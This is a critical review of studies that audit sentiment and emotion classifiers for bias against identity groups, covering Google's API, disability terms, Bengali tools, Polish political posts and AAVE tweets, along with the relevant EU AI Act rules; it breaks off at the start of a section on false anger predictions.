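Google opened its Cloud Natural Language service to outside developers in July 2016. One of its functions scores a text's sentiment from −1 (negative) to 1 (positive), and Google advertised it as a way to learn what people on social media think of a product. In October 2017 a reporter tried it on short sentences about identity. According to Motherboard's *Google's Sentiment Analyzer Thinks Being Gay Is Bad* (2017), "I'm Christian" got a positive score, "I'm a Sikh" a higher one and "I'm a Jew" a slightly negative one.

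The scores for sexuality drew the most attention. Engadget's *Google's sentiment analysis API is just as biased as humans* (2017) reports scores of 0 for "I'm straight", −0.2 for "I'm gay" and −0.4 for "I'm homosexual". PinkNews' *Google's new artificial intelligence bot thinks gay people are bad* reports 0.1 for "I'm straight" and the same −0.4 for "I'm homosexual". "Gay bar" and "gay club" scored −0.1, so merely naming the type of venue could lower a review's score.

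A Google spokesperson apologized and said the company was improving its models. The spokesperson promised to "correct this specific case" and called more inclusive algorithms crucial. Google did not say what text it had trained the service on, so outsiders could only guess at the cause. "Homosexual" lowered the sentiment score twice as much as "gay", although the two words refer to the same people. A likely reason is that hostile writers use "homosexual" more often than friendly ones do.

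The reporters tried only a few sentences and published the ones with striking scores, so their examples cannot show how biased the service was overall. The examples are also a poor basis for a repair, because Google could have fixed "I'm homosexual" with a special rule without changing how the model scored thousands of other sentences.

### Measuring how much a word moves the score

Three Google researchers later published a more systematic way to check. Prabhakaran, Hutchinson and Mitchell (2019), in *Perturbation Sensitivity Analysis to Detect Unintended Model Biases*, extended the swap test to real comments. They take a set X of sentences, replace one word in each with every term n from a list N, and run the model f on all the versions. Three of their measures matter here:

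- ScoreSens = average over x in X of [f(xₙ) − f(x)]
- ScoreDev = average over x in X of the standard deviation of f(xₙ) across the terms in N
- LabelDist = average over n in N of [1 − |A ∩ Bₙ| / |A ∪ Bₙ|]

In these formulas, x is the original sentence and xₙ is the version with term n. ScoreSens measures how far a term moves the score on average, and in which direction. If three sentences score 0.2, 0 and −0.3, and their versions with "blind" score −0.1, −0.3 and −0.5, the differences are −0.3, −0.3 and −0.2, and ScoreSens is −0.27. ScoreDev measures how much the score for one sentence varies as the term changes.

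LabelDist measures changes in labels. A is the set of sentences that had a given label before the replacement, and Bₙ is the set that has that label afterwards. If 5 of 10 sentences were negative at first, and the same 5 plus 3 others are negative with "blind", the two sets have 5 sentences in common out of 8 in total, so the distance is 1 − 5/8 = 0.375. This differs from the share of sentences that changed, which is 30%.

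Prabhakaran and colleagues tried the method on 1,000 comments from each of four collections (two from Facebook, one from Reddit and one from a fitness forum). They replaced "he" or "she" with the names of controversial public figures. The highest and lowest sentiment scores for the same comment differed by 0.36 to 0.42 on average, on a scale from −1 to 1. In a separate example, "I hate Katy Perry" scored −0.1 and "I hate Rihanna" scored −0.6.

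The method assumes that the replaced word should not affect the sentiment score. Prabhakaran and colleagues point out that this assumption fails for "he is like Hitler" and "he is like Gandhi". It holds better for "My blind neighbour has a butterfly garden", because the neighbour's blindness does not make the sentence less pleasant.

### Conversations about disability with the group changed

In *Identification of Bias Against People with Disabilities in Sentiment Analysis*, Venkit and Wilson (2021) examined whether low scores for comments about disability come from the comments or from the tools. They collected 238 posts and 1,782 comments from Reddit's disability forum and about 53,000 tweets that contained "disability" or "disabled". From these they kept 211 simple sentences, 70 from Reddit and 141 from Twitter.

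In each sentence they replaced "disability" or "disabled" with terms from four lists of five:

- clinical terms, such as "hearing loss", "visual impairment" and "depression"
- everyday terms, such as "deaf", "blind" and "mentally handicapped"
- terms for people without a disability, such as "neurotypical"
- ordinary adjectives, such as "tall" and "muscular"

This produced 4,201 sentences, with the same surrounding text for all four lists.

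In *Automated Ableism*, Venkit, Srinath and Wilson (2023) expanded the work, adding a control version of each sentence with no group mentioned and changing the ordinary adjectives to "good", "new", "great", "big" and "high". "Good" and "great" are praise, so the terms for people without a disability make a fairer comparison.

Both papers also use the Bias Identification Test in Sentiment (BITS), a corpus modelled on the Equity Evaluation Corpus. Five of its ten templates are neutral, like "I am a [group] student", and five contain an emotion word, like "The dinner with my [group] sibling was [event word]". The emotion words cover anger, disgust, fear, happiness, sadness, and pleasant and unpleasant surprise. Venkit and colleagues corrected the grammar by hand, so that a clinical term appears in a phrase like "the neighbour with visual impairment". The 2023 version has 1,920 sentences, 420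 of which mention no group.

### Results for four tools

The audits tested two sentiment tools that use lexicons and two that use trained models. VADER, written for social media, combines a lexicon with rules for features such as negation and capital letters. TextBlob, a Python package, also uses a lexicon by default. Google's service and DistilBERT, a smaller and faster version of BERT, were trained on text. The audits also covered two toxicity detectors, which rated sentences with the everyday terms as significantly more toxic.

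The table gives the 2023 ScoreSens values, which are the average changes in BITS scores when a term from each list is added.

| Tool | Clinical terms | Everyday terms | Terms for people without a disability | Ordinary adjectives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VADER | −0.25 | −0.05 | 0.01 | 0.04 |
| TextBlob | 0.00 | −0.21 | 0.00 | −0.04 |
| DistilBERT | −0.13 | −0.15 | −0.06 | −0.05 |
| Google | −0.04 | −0.02 | −0.02 | −0.05 |

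The altered conversations show a similar pattern. VADER averaged −0.27 with clinical terms and 0.02 with terms for people without a disability. DistilBERT averaged −0.44 and −0.12. Venkit and colleagues conclude that all the tools are biased against disabled people, and that the bias comes from associations the models learned in training. The claim of bias is convincing for VADER, TextBlob and DistilBERT, but training cannot explain the bias in a lexicon such as VADER's, which contains ratings that people gave to individual words.

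The direction of the results is more reliable than their exact sizes. In the 2021 paper, the Reddit averages for VADER, TextBlob and DistilBERT are identical to VADER's scores on the first three BITS templates, which looks like a copying error. In the 2023 paper, the five clinical terms lower DistilBERT's score by an average of 0.33 when listed individually, but by 0.13 when reported as a group. The significance tests also treat thousands of sentences as independent, although the conversations contain only 211 different originals.

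The group term affected DistilBERT's scores most in neutral sentences. In the 2021 template scores, "They are parents of a [group] child" averaged −0.92 with clinical terms and 0.95 with terms for people without a disability, a gap almost as wide as the full scale. Across the five emotional templates, the averages for the two sets of terms were only about 0.2 apart. Venkit and Wilson observed that DistilBERT gives few scores near zero. It tends to score even a plain statement of fact as strongly positive or strongly negative, and changing the disability term can change which of the two it gives.

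### Google six years after the apology

Google's service reacted least to disability terms. On BITS, clinical terms such as "autistic" lowered its scores by 0.04, which Venkit and colleagues report as significant, but ordinary adjectives such as "big" lowered them by 0.05. This comparison does not show much disability bias. "Depression" had the largest effect, at −0.11, but it is the hardest term on the list to judge because it names an emotional state as well as an illness.

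Other figures are less favourable to Google. In the conversations, clinical terms averaged −0.09 and terms for people without a disability averaged −0.01. The gap is wider in the template scores from 2021. The template "I am a [group] student" averaged −0.20 with clinical terms and 0.04 with terms for people without a disability. Across all ten templates, the averages were −0.17 and −0.02 respectively.

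The difference between the two papers' results for Google may come from the calculations rather than from improvements to its service. VADER's results for everyday terms shrank in the same way, from −0.18 on most of the neutral templates to −0.05 in the 2023 summary, and VADER does not learn from new data.

Neither audit tests whether Google kept its promise, because BITS has no terms for sexuality. A 2017 fix for bias against gay people might have done nothing to reduce bias against people with hearing loss. The audits suggest that by 2023 any remaining disability bias in Google's service was small compared with that of the free alternatives.

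### Why a lexicon is not neutral

Scores from the two lexicon tools shifted in response to individual terms by some of the largest amounts, as these 2023 values show. A lexicon can seem like the safer choice because it has not learned prejudice from millions of web pages, and anyone can open the file and read the values.

| Term | VADER | TextBlob | DistilBERT | Google |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| hearing loss | −0.24 | 0.00 | −0.34 | −0.07 |
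| deaf | 0.01 | −0.34 | −0.31 | −0.02 |
| visual impairment | 0.01 | 0.00 | −0.36 | 0.00 |
| blind | −0.32 | −0.45 | −0.26 | −0.02 |
| depression | −0.47 | 0.00 | −0.31 | −0.11 |
| autistic | 0.01 | −0.19 | −0.34 | −0.02 |

VADER penalises "hearing loss" but not "deaf", and TextBlob does the opposite. The difference comes from their lexicons, since neither program represents the concept of deafness. VADER's lexicon gives "loss" a negative value, which makes sense for a lost match or job. TextBlob's consists mostly of adjectives, so it rates "deaf" but not "hearing loss". Following a style guide and replacing "deaf" with "hearing loss" would therefore raise a text's TextBlob score and lower its VADER score.

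One word can greatly change a sentence's score because VADER adds up the values of the words, which run from −4 to 4, and converts the sum s into a score with the formula s/√(s² + 15). "Friend" has a value of 2.2, so "I have a neurotypical friend" scores 2.2/√19.84 = 0.49. This matches the average that Venkit and Wilson report for the template with terms for people without a disability. A disability term with a value of −1.7 lowers the sum to 0.5 and the score to 0.13. In a sentence with no other rated words, the same term lowers the score from 0 to −0.40. Short comments often contain only one or two rated words, so a disability term tends to affect their scores the most.

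People choose the words in a lexicon and rate each one, usually without seeing it in a sentence. Someone rating "blind" on its own may think of blind rage, a blind alley or losing one's sight. The same rating is then applied to the word when a blind student describes her weekend. TextBlob gave "My neighbour is a black person" a score of −0.16 and "My neighbour is a tall person" a score of 0. A negative value for "black" may suit a phrase like "a black mood", but TextBlob also applies it to descriptions of people.

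DistilBERT's bias is more evenly spread. All ten disability terms lowered its score, by between 0.15 and 0.38, including "visual impairment", which neither lexicon tool penalised. A model that learned from text can respond to terms that nobody rated. In principle, it can also use context to distinguish "blind" in "blind student" from "blind" in "blind rage", but the BITS results suggest that DistilBERT often fails to do so.

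Lexicon bias is easy to find and repair. A developer can delete the value for "blind" in a minute, though the tool will then miss "blind rage". DistilBERT can't be fixed by editing one line, and Google's customers can't change its model at all.

### Thirteen Bengali tools

English has dozens of sentiment tools, but Bengali has far fewer, despite having a comparable number of speakers. For *The "Colonial Impulse" of Natural Language Processing* (2024), Das, Guha and colleagues searched for Bengali tools in November 2022 on PyPI, the main directory of Python packages, and GitHub, where programmers share code. They found 33 candidates, 13 of which worked or came with enough code and data to rebuild.

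All 13 are trained models, from simple statistical classifiers to neural networks. Most were trained on data from social media, blogs, news sites or other online platforms. Das and colleagues had to train nine of them from the published materials. Their results for those nine therefore describe the models a user would get by following the instructions, which may differ slightly from the developers' versions.

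The test sentences come from the existing Bengali Identity Bias Evaluation Dataset, which uses templates and sources such as Wikipedia, classic literature, legal documents and human rights reports. It contains 25,396 sentence pairs that differ only in the gender they mention (women or men), 11,724 that differ only in religion (Hindus or Muslims), and 13,528 that differ only in nationality (Bangladeshis or Indians). Das and colleagues converted every tool's output to a scale from 0 (negative) to 1 (positive).

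### Naming an identity and implying it

Other pairs imply the identity without naming it. Bengali pronouns do not show gender, but most first names do. Names and words for relatives also often suggest a religion. Hindus usually call an elder sister *didi*, while Muslims call her *apa*. For nationality, the dataset has 8,834 pairs that use the everyday vocabulary of either Bangladesh or Indian West Bengal. Bangladeshis typically call water *pani*, while Indian Bengalis call it *jol*.

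Unlike most swap tests, the vocabulary pairs can test for bias about the people who write a text. A sentence about water freezing in a glass mentions no person or nation, but the choice between *pani* and *jol* suggests where the writer comes from, so a lower score for one version would be evidence of such bias. The pairs that say "Bangladeshi" or "Indian" test for bias about the people a text mentions. Das and colleagues combine both kinds of pair in their nationality results, so a tool that favours Bangladeshis might be responding to the country's name, to its vocabulary or to both.

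For gender and religion, the implicit sentences have almost no influence on the results. They are not paired, so Das and colleagues drew equal numbers for each group and entered the two averages as just one pair among 11,724. The religion results therefore come almost entirely from sentences that openly mention Hindus or Muslims.

Das and colleagues also found that, for both nationalities, sentences that named the identity scored lower than sentences that implied it. They conclude that the tools treat explicit mentions of these identities as negative. But the two sets of sentences also differ in content. One of their explicit examples describes a romantic comedy from Bangladesh, while the implicit example is about freezing water. If sentences that name a country come from human rights reports more often, even an unbiased tool would score them lower.

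### Which way the tools leaned

Kiritchenko and Mohammad had used t-tests, which assume that the differences roughly follow a bell curve. The Bengali scores did not, so Das and colleagues used the Wilcoxon signed-rank test. It ranks the differences by size, ignoring their direction, then adds up the ranks separately for each direction. Suppose four pairs differ by 0.01, −0.02, 0.05 and 0.08, where a positive number means that the Muslim version scored higher. The ranks are 1, 2, 3 and 4, so the positive differences add up to 8 and the negative one to 2. Over thousands of pairs, a large imbalance is very unlikely to arise by chance.

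They set a strict significance threshold of 0.0025, split the data into ten parts, and repeated each test on every part. A tool counted as biased only if at least eight of the ten tests were significant in the same direction.

| Identity | Tools that favoured each group | Tools with no consistent difference |
|---|---|---|
| Gender | women 5, men 4 | 4 |
| Religion | Muslims 5, Hindus 4 | 4 |
| Nationality | Bangladeshis 10, Indians 2 | 1 |

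Every tool was biased in at least one of the three respects. The repeated tests make it unlikely that these biases are due to chance, but they do not measure how large the biases are. Each tenth of the gender data has about 2,500 pairs, enough for even a very small difference to pass the test if it is consistent.

Here too, a single example can misrepresent a tool's overall bias. Over the whole dataset, the tool that Das and colleagues call T1 gave significantly lower scores to Muslims. Yet it gave "I talked to elder sister yesterday" a score of 0.00003 with the Hindu word *didi* and 0.99 with the Muslim word *apa*. This pair shows how erratic T1 is, but on its own it would wrongly suggest that the tool is generally biased against Hindus.

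### A colonial pattern?

Das and colleagues interpret these results through the history of Bengal. British rulers sorted its people into fixed categories, made religion the basis for dividing the region in 1947, and contrasted the "manly Englishman" with the "effeminate Bengali". The dialect of West Bengal's upper-caste Hindu elite became the standard for printing, while many people came to associate eastern dialects with peasants and refugees. Das and colleagues argue that sentiment tools share a "colonial impulse" because they apply one measure to everyone, reduce people to categories and rank the categories, and so revive colonial hierarchies.

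The results do support their criticism of a universal measure. When all 13 tools scored the same sentences about one group, on average more than 75 of the 78 possible pairs of tools gave significantly different mean scores. A researcher who compares attitudes towards Hindus and Muslims could get opposite answers by choosing a different tool.

The evidence for a colonial hierarchy is much weaker. Ten of the 13 tools favoured Bangladeshis, whereas tools that had inherited the old ranking should favour Hindus, Indians and the dialect of West Bengal. The tools split five to four on religion and on gender. If coin tosses had decided the preferences of the 12 tools that consistently favoured one nationality, a split at least as uneven as ten to two would occur about 4% of the time. Several tools also share training data, so the preference for Bangladeshis may have fewer independent causes than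 the count of ten suggests.

A simpler explanation is that Bangladeshis build most Bengali language technology and train it on Bangladeshi websites. Das and colleagues raise this possibility. They asked the developers about their backgrounds and got answers for seven tools, six made by Bangladeshis. Five of those favour Bangladeshis, but so does the only tool with Indian developers. They found no significant link between a developer's identity and a tool's bias, though seven tools are far too few to rule one out. Comparing how each training corpus describes Bangladeshis and Indians would be a better test.

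The history is more useful for explaining why these biases matter. Earlier research found that Bengali speakers in both countries suspect online moderators of favouring the other side. A site that removes comments with low sentiment scores could unintentionally confirm that suspicion, and the side that lost out would depend on which sentiment package its programmers had installed.

### Text-only classifiers and the EU AI Act

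The EU's AI Act does not treat a classifier that reads only text as an emotion recognition system. The European Commission's *Article 3* defines these as systems that infer people's emotions or intentions "on the basis of their biometric data", meaning data from the technical processing of physical, physiological or behavioural characteristics, such as facial images. The Commission's guidelines on prohibited practices apply this definition to the ban on emotion recognition in workplaces and schools. The ban therefore does not cover inferring emotions from written text, according to CMS's *EU Commission issues guidelines on prohibited AI practices part II*. However, the guidelines count keystrokes as biometric, according to Technology's Legal Edge's *EU AI Act spotlight on emotional recognition systems in the workplace* (2025). The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification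 of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) also require biometric data before emotion recognition counts as high-risk, and say that a moderation tool which scans text or pictures does not categorise content on the basis of biometric data. The final version was due by the end of 2026, and the high-risk rules for standalone systems will apply from December 2027, according to the European Partnership for Democracy's *Intentionality Unlocked*. The Commission's transparency guidelines of July 2026 (European Commission, 2026) repeat the biometric definition, so the duty to tell people that an emotion recognition system is analysing them does not extend to text-only classifiers either. Such a classifier can still be high-risk because of its use, for instance if an employer screens job applications with it, but a site that scores its users' comments for anger falls outside the Act's rules on emotion recognition.

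## Polish political posts: bias that comes from the people who label

The audit of Bengali tools compared their biases with the backgrounds of their developers, while *High Risk of Political Bias in Black Box Emotion Inference Models* (Plisiecki, Lenartowicz and colleagues, 2024) looked at the people who label the training texts. The researchers' own Polish emotion model gave politicians of the ruling coalition lower valence scores than other politicians, and they attribute this to the annotators' political opinions. Unlike the GoEmotions annotators, who may have misread American slang because they lived far from it, the Polish annotators knew their country's politics well, so they probably had opinions about the people in the posts.

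### Ten thousand posts and twenty annotators

The corpus comes from *Predicting Emotion Intensity in Polish Political Texts* (Plisiecki, Flakus and colleagues, 2024). It contains 10,000 short texts from Twitter, Facebook and YouTube, written by journalists, politicians, campaigning organisations and ordinary users. The researchers used a lexicon to pick mostly emotional texts.

Twenty psychology students, 80% of them women, rated the texts for six emotions, valence and arousal (how calm or excited a feeling is). Five students rated each text, and each student rated about 2,500 texts. One person's opinions therefore affect the labels far more than in KOTE, where each annotator labelled about 80 comments. The students were told to rate the emotion they read in the text, not their own reaction to it.

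The researchers then fine-tuned a Polish version of RoBERTa. Its valence scores on new texts had a correlation of 0.87 with the students' ratings, where 1 would be a perfect match.

### How much a politician's name changes the score

Plisiecki and colleagues took the names of 24 politicians from national trust polls. The model scored each name both by itself and in 16 sentences, eight neutral (such as "[Name] went to the store to buy groceries") and eight political (such as "[Name] is a staunch supporter of free trade agreements"). The names by themselves scored between 42.3 and 56.6 on a scale from 0 to 100.

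To see whether these differences follow party lines, the researchers fitted a regression:

valence = β₀ + β(party) + β(gender) + error

Here β₀ is the predicted score for a man from United Right, the ruling coalition at the time. For names alone, it is 45.4. The predicted score for a man from Civic Coalition, a centrist opposition group, is 5.8 points higher, at 51.2. The regression gives more weight to politicians who appear in more training texts and leaves out two who appear in none.

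R², the share of variance explained, compares the regression's errors with how much politicians differ from the average. If the squared differences add up to 100 and the squared errors to 33, R² is 67%. Party and gender explained 67% of the variance for names alone, 52% for neutral sentences and 66% for political ones.

These percentages are less impressive than they seem, because with 22 politicians and five coefficients, a regression on random scores would explain about 24% on average. The researchers therefore shuffled the scores 100,000 times to see how often an equally strong pattern appeared by chance. This happened in 0.8%, 4.9% and 1.8% of the shuffles, so the overall pattern is probably real. Party alone explained 49% for names, and 5.1% of the shuffles matched that, just above the usual 5% threshold.

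The gender result is based on two women, Beata Szydło and Elżbieta Witek, both from United Right. Their names scored almost 10 points higher than those of men in the same coalition, but two people are too few to show how the model treats women in general.

R² also doesn't measure the size of a bias. The gap between Civic Coalition and United Right was only 2.3 points in political sentences. A gap this small hardly matters for a single post, but it could mislead a researcher who compares the average tone of thousands of posts about the two parties.

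### Removing the posts that name the politicians

The researchers found 459 training texts that named one of the politicians, fewer than 6% of the total. They removed these texts and trained a second model in the same way.

| | Names alone | Neutral sentences | Political sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variance explained, original model | 67% | 52% | 66% |
| Variance explained, after removal | 42% | 22% | 10% |
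| Civic Coalition's lead over United Right, original model | 5.8 points | 3.7 points | 2.3 points |
| Civic Coalition's lead over United Right, after removal | 1.6 points | 0.9 points | 0.8 points |

For the sentences, party and gender now explained less than expected by chance. Some bias may remain for names alone, although that result was no longer significant either.

In the Polish test, the labelled examples seem to have added more bias than they corrected. This is also relevant to the concern that the GoEmotions placeholders stop fine-tuning from correcting associations learned in pretraining.

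Some of the remaining bias could come from texts about Lech Kaczyński, a former president who shared a surname with his twin brother Jarosław, the politician mentioned most in the training texts. Pretraining is another possible source. In *Analyzing Political Bias in LLMs via Target-Oriented Sentiment Classification*, Elbouanani, Dufraisse and Popescu (2025) put 1,319 politicians' names into 450 sentences and asked seven large language models how positive each sentence was about the politician. The models favoured left-wing and centrist politicians over right-wing ones, although the researchers had not trained them on labels for this task.

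### The annotators or the posts?

Removing a post removes both its text and its label, so the experiment can't show which of them caused the bias. If many posts accuse Jarosław Kaczyński of ruining the courts, annotators of any party would label them as negative, and the model could learn to score his name lower from accurate labels. The organisations in the corpus include the Women's Strike, a judges' association and several gay rights groups, which had reasons to criticise his party's government.

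Plisiecki and colleagues tried to rule this out by adding the average valence label of the posts about each politician to the regression. This average explained 17.5% of the variance on its own but added almost nothing once party was included. However, the averages come from the annotators' own labels, so if the annotators had rated posts about the ruling coalition too negatively, the averages should reflect that too. The weak result is therefore some evidence against both explanations, though the averages may be too noisy to tell, since half of the politicians appear in fewer than nine posts.

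Public trust in each politician also explained little, which suggests that the model's bias doesn't just reflect national opinion. But the bias could still come from the posts rather than the annotators, because the journalists and campaigners who wrote many of them are not typical of the public either.

Five months after the labelling, the researchers sent the annotators two survey questions, and 15 of the 20 replied anonymously. All 15 agreed that gay and lesbian people should be free to live as they wish. Five agreed that the government should reduce income differences, five disagreed and five were neutral.

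Names from Confederation, a right-wing to far-right party, scored 6.2 points higher than United Right's, and the New Left's scored only 3.0 points higher, though neither estimate is precise. One might have expected such annotators to favour the New Left and mark down Confederation. The researchers suggest that the annotators may have disliked the government more than they favoured any ideology. Posts that criticise the government would produce the same pattern. The survey did not include a question about which party the annotators supported. The journal version, *High risk of political bias in black box emotion inference models* (2025), describes this only as "tentative evidence".

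Earlier research supports Plisiecki and colleagues' explanation better than their own survey does. They cite a study in which people coding political texts were more likely to read a sentence as favouring immigration if they thought it came from a left-wing party.

There is good evidence that the labelled posts caused most of the bias, but only suggestive evidence that the annotators' opinions did. A direct test would be to have similar annotators relabel the 459 posts with the names hidden, as Govindarajan and colleagues did with tweets by members of Congress. If ratings then rose for posts about United Right but not for posts about other parties, the annotators' opinions would be the likely cause.

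### Hiding the words from the model

Plisiecki and colleagues do not recommend removing posts, partly because doing so left some bias in place. Removing posts also requires knowing in advance which names to look for. Plisiecki (2026), in *Reducing social biases in text-based emotion prediction using semantic blinding*, keeps all the posts and their labels but hides the words from the model. The sentence "I am not happy" shows how this works.

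In the first stage, a separate model assigns emotional values to words. Plisiecki and Sobieszek (2023) developed this kind of model in *Extrapolation of affective norms using transformer-based neural networks* to extend lexicons to unrated words. "Happy" gets a high valence, while "I", "am" and "not" get none because the program skips negations and very common words.

In the second stage, a program called spaCy analyses the grammar. It identifies "I" as the subject, "happy" as an adjective describing it, and "not" as a negation, then links the words accordingly. The words themselves are now gone, leaving a pronoun, a verb, a negation and an adjective with a high valence, along with their positions and links. The program also adds a node, or connection point, for the sentence and links it to every word.

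In the third stage, a neural network passes the emotional values along these links:

h′ᵢ = ReLU(hᵢ + Σⱼ sᵢⱼhⱼ)

Here hᵢ is a list of 512 numbers for word i, calculated from its emotional value and position. The factor sᵢⱼ, between −1 and 1, controls how much word j contributes to word i. The network calculates it from the numbers for word j, the two parts of speech and the type of link. ReLU replaces negative results with zero. For example, if one of the 512 numbers is 0.8 for "happy" and the factor is 0.5, "happy" adds 0.4 to the corresponding number for the sentence node.

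Finally, the network weights the words and the sentence node and combines them into a score between 0 and 1. It gives "I am happy" a valence of 0.68 and "I am not happy" a valence of 0.43.

The network still learns from the annotators' labels. But if their dislike of a politician led them to rate posts about that person too low, the network cannot link those ratings to a name missing from its training data, so the bias looks like random error.

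### Accuracy compared with lexicons and a transformer

Plisiecki compared the blinded model with lexicon methods and with RoBERTa, a transformer like BERT. The comparison used GoEmotions, the Polish posts and EmoBank, a corpus of about 10,000 English sentences from news, blogs, fiction and letters. The GoEmotions figures are averages over six emotions, and the others are correlations with the annotators' ratings.

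| Corpus and measure | Lexicon method | Blinded model | Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GoEmotions, accuracy | 84% | 89% | 95% |
| GoEmotions, precision | 56% | 66% | 83% |
| GoEmotions, recall | 37% | 61% | 82% |
| EmoBank, valence | 0.45 | 0.62 | 0.75 |
| EmoBank, arousal | 0.25 | 0.45 | 0.48 |
| Polish posts, valence | 0.57 | 0.72 | 0.88 |
| Polish posts, arousal | 0.33 | 0.62 | 0.75 |

The blinded model is clearly better than the lexicons. VADER reached only 0.46 for valence on EmoBank.

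Plisiecki calls the blinded model's loss of accuracy against the transformer slight, citing the difference of 5.7 percentage points on GoEmotions. That figure is misleading because each emotion is scored separately. A model that labels an angry comment as sad is wrong about anger and sadness but is counted as correct on joy, fear, disgust and surprise. Each wrong label therefore adds two errors across the six emotions. The blinded model's six error rates add up to 66%, so it mislabelled about 33% of the comments. The same calculation gives about 16% for the transformer.

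This was also an easier task than ordinary emotion classification. Plisiecki's preprint *Eradicating Social Biases in Sentiment Analysis using Semantic Blinding* (2024) used only 4,819 GoEmotions comments, about 8% of the corpus, and left out neutral ones. Even so, the blinded model missed 65% of the comments labelled as disgust.

### How much bias remained

Plisiecki repeated the regression on the Polish politicians using the blinded model's scores. Party and gender explained 8% of the variance for names alone, 14% for neutral sentences and 10% for political ones, all less than the 24% expected from random scores.

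The result is convincing for neutral sentences, where Civic Coalition's lead fell from 3.7 points to 0.2, with a 95% confidence interval of about −2.8 to 3.1. For names alone, the interval is about −7 to 9, which still includes the transformer's 5.8-point lead. The two women's names scored 8.1 points higher than the names of United Right's men, compared with 9.8 in the transformer. Plisiecki acknowledges that the test could have missed a real effect here.

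The published regression errors also imply that scores for names alone varied about a fifth more between politicians in the blinded model than in the transformer. The differences no longer followed party lines, but the names still affected the score. Some of the 2018 competition systems similarly passed their bias test with large differences that had no consistent direction.

A second test measured how much of the transformer's party and gender pattern remained in the blinded model. Plisiecki subtracted that pattern from the blinded model's scores and checked how strongly the result depended on it. The slope would be 0 if the blinded model had the same bias and −1 if it had none. It was −0.78, so about 22% of the pattern remained, though given the margin of error the true figure could be anywhere from zero to about 60%. A third test compared the two models' scores directly and gave 0.78,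 but it is almost the same calculation with the sign reversed, so it adds little independent evidence.

Blinding therefore probably removed much of the party bias. These tests cover only Polish politicians and do not show how the method treats religion, race or disability.

### What blinding lets through and what it loses

Plisiecki argues that the network cannot learn a social bias because it never receives the words as input. This is a good argument about bias in the labels, but the word values from the first stage can be biased too. They come from a pretrained transformer that rates surnames and group names along with words like "happy". In English, its valence ratings correlate at 0.95 with human ratings. Plisiecki (2025) reports in *Words, Vectors, and Feelings* that accuracy falls by about 11% for words unlike those in the transformer's training lexicon.

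For GoEmotions, the word values came from models trained on the NRC Emotion Intensity Lexicon. Zad, Jimenez and Finlayson (2021), in *Hell Hath No Fury?*, found that a related list, the NRC Emotion Lexicon, links "lesbian" with disgust and sadness. If the first stage gives "lesbian" a disgust value of 0.4, the network receives "My lesbian neighbour fed the cat" as a sentence with an adjective rated as disgusting. An ordinary model could learn from friendly comments that "lesbian" does not signal disgust, but the blinded model can't if "lesbian" and "rotten" have the same values, because it cannot tell the two words apart.

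Plisiecki considers bias in the word values "a small possibility" and points out that a user can correct them. The audits of VADER and TextBlob suggest that such bias is more likely than that, since single disability terms changed both tools' scores considerably. The values are easier to correct than a transformer, but someone has to decide which groups to check, and Plisiecki presents not having to make that decision as the method's main advantage over other remedies. The paper's title changed from "Eradicating" to "Reducing", which fits the evidence better.

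Blinding also discards meaning that the word values don't capture. "The bus waited for me" and "The bus left without me" have the same grammatical structure. If the first stage gives "waited" and "left" the same value, the network's output is the same for both sentences. The network also handles negation crudely. "I am happy, and tall" gets a valence of 0.69, but "I am happy, and not tall" gets 0.43, the same as "I am not happy".

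A less drastic option is to hide only the names. Elbouanani and colleagues replaced politicians' names with invented but plausible ones, which made the language models' ratings more consistent and, in most cases, slightly more accurate. This method works only for names that a program can find and replace.

None of these methods hides how a person writes. The blinded network relies on grammar, so if annotators who don't speak a dialect mistake its grammar for anger, the network can still learn that mistake.

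## Tweets in African American Vernacular English: false predictions of anger

Unlike most of the cases so far, dialect bias concerns the people who write a text rather than the people it mentions. *Demographic Dialectal Variation in Social Media* (2016) introduced a corpus of 830,000 tweets aligned with African American demographics and warned that sentiment analysis might misrepresent the opinions of people who write in a dialect.

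In November 2025 Dorn and colleagues tested whether emotion classifiers misread AAVE. They began with 5.8 million location-tagged tweets posted in Los Angeles County between September 2010 and November 2014. Removing very short tweets and those with links left 2.7 million.

### A score for dialect features

The data don't show who speaks AAVE, so Dorn and colleagues measured how much of it each tweet contains. They adapted a method for recorded speech from *Automatic Dialect Density Estimation for African American English* (2022), which treats dialect as a matter of degree. That paper's simplest measure divides the number of dialect features in an utterance by the number of words. The researchers instead gave each tweet a value from 0 to 1 on each of 15 features and took the average.

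Some features are grammatical, such as "be" for something that happens regularly ("I be out every Friday") or a missing "is" ("She a nurse"). Others are words and spellings, such as "finna" (about to) and "iont" (I don't). Two involve words that outsiders often consider profane: the n-word in its reclaimed form, and "ass" as part of a pronoun ("his ass" for "him") or for emphasis ("some random-ass bar").

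A tweet counts as dialect-heavy if it scores at least 0.07, so a tweet with only two of the 15 features can qualify. If two features have a value of 1 and the other 13 a value of 0, the score is 2/15, or 0.13. A single feature gives 1/15, or 0.067, just below the cut-off.

The score can be wrong for single tweets. Its slang list includes "nun" as a spelling of "nothing", so a tweet about a nun would score too high. On average it works well, correlating at 0.68 with the share of African American residents in a neighbourhood. But it measures the language of a tweet, not the race of the writer, since many African Americans don't use AAVE and many other people use parts of it.

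### Who decides whether a tweet is angry?

Twelve annotators labelled a sample of 875 tweets, just under half of them dialect-heavy. They rated each of seven emotions as absent, slight or strong. The study used all annotators' labels except on the dialect-heavy tweets, where it used only those of the three African American annotators who speak AAVE.

Dorn and colleagues chose this rule because earlier research found that White people often mistake African Americans' positive feelings for negative ones and read their ambiguous expressions as anger. For example, a White reader can take "You're a fool" as an insult when it is friendly teasing between Black friends.

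Three speakers are enough to show that fluent readers see no anger in many tweets that a model labels angry. They also agreed well with each other about anger, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.71, compared with 0.50 among the nine outsiders. Kappa is 0 when two people agree as often as chance predicts and 1 when they always agree. For example, if two people agree on 85% of tweets and chance would give 50%, kappa is (0.85 − 0.50)/(1 − 0.50) = 0.70.

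However, three people can't represent millions of speakers, so the researchers call their labels "silver" rather than "gold". Two speakers labelled 76% of the dialect-heavy tweets, and one labelled the other 24%. None of them had written the tweets, and Li and colleagues found that sharing an author's background helps annotators only a little. Four of the 12 annotators also co-wrote the study, so they may have known what it was meant to test.

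The two kinds of tweet had different annotators, which complicates the comparison. The speakers saw more of every emotion in AAVE tweets than outsiders did, including anger, except for disgust in dialect-heavy tweets. Their labels should therefore make a model's predictions of anger more likely to count as correct. The speakers also labelled tweets from the other half, so a comparison based on their labels alone would remove this complication.

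### More false anger, less joy

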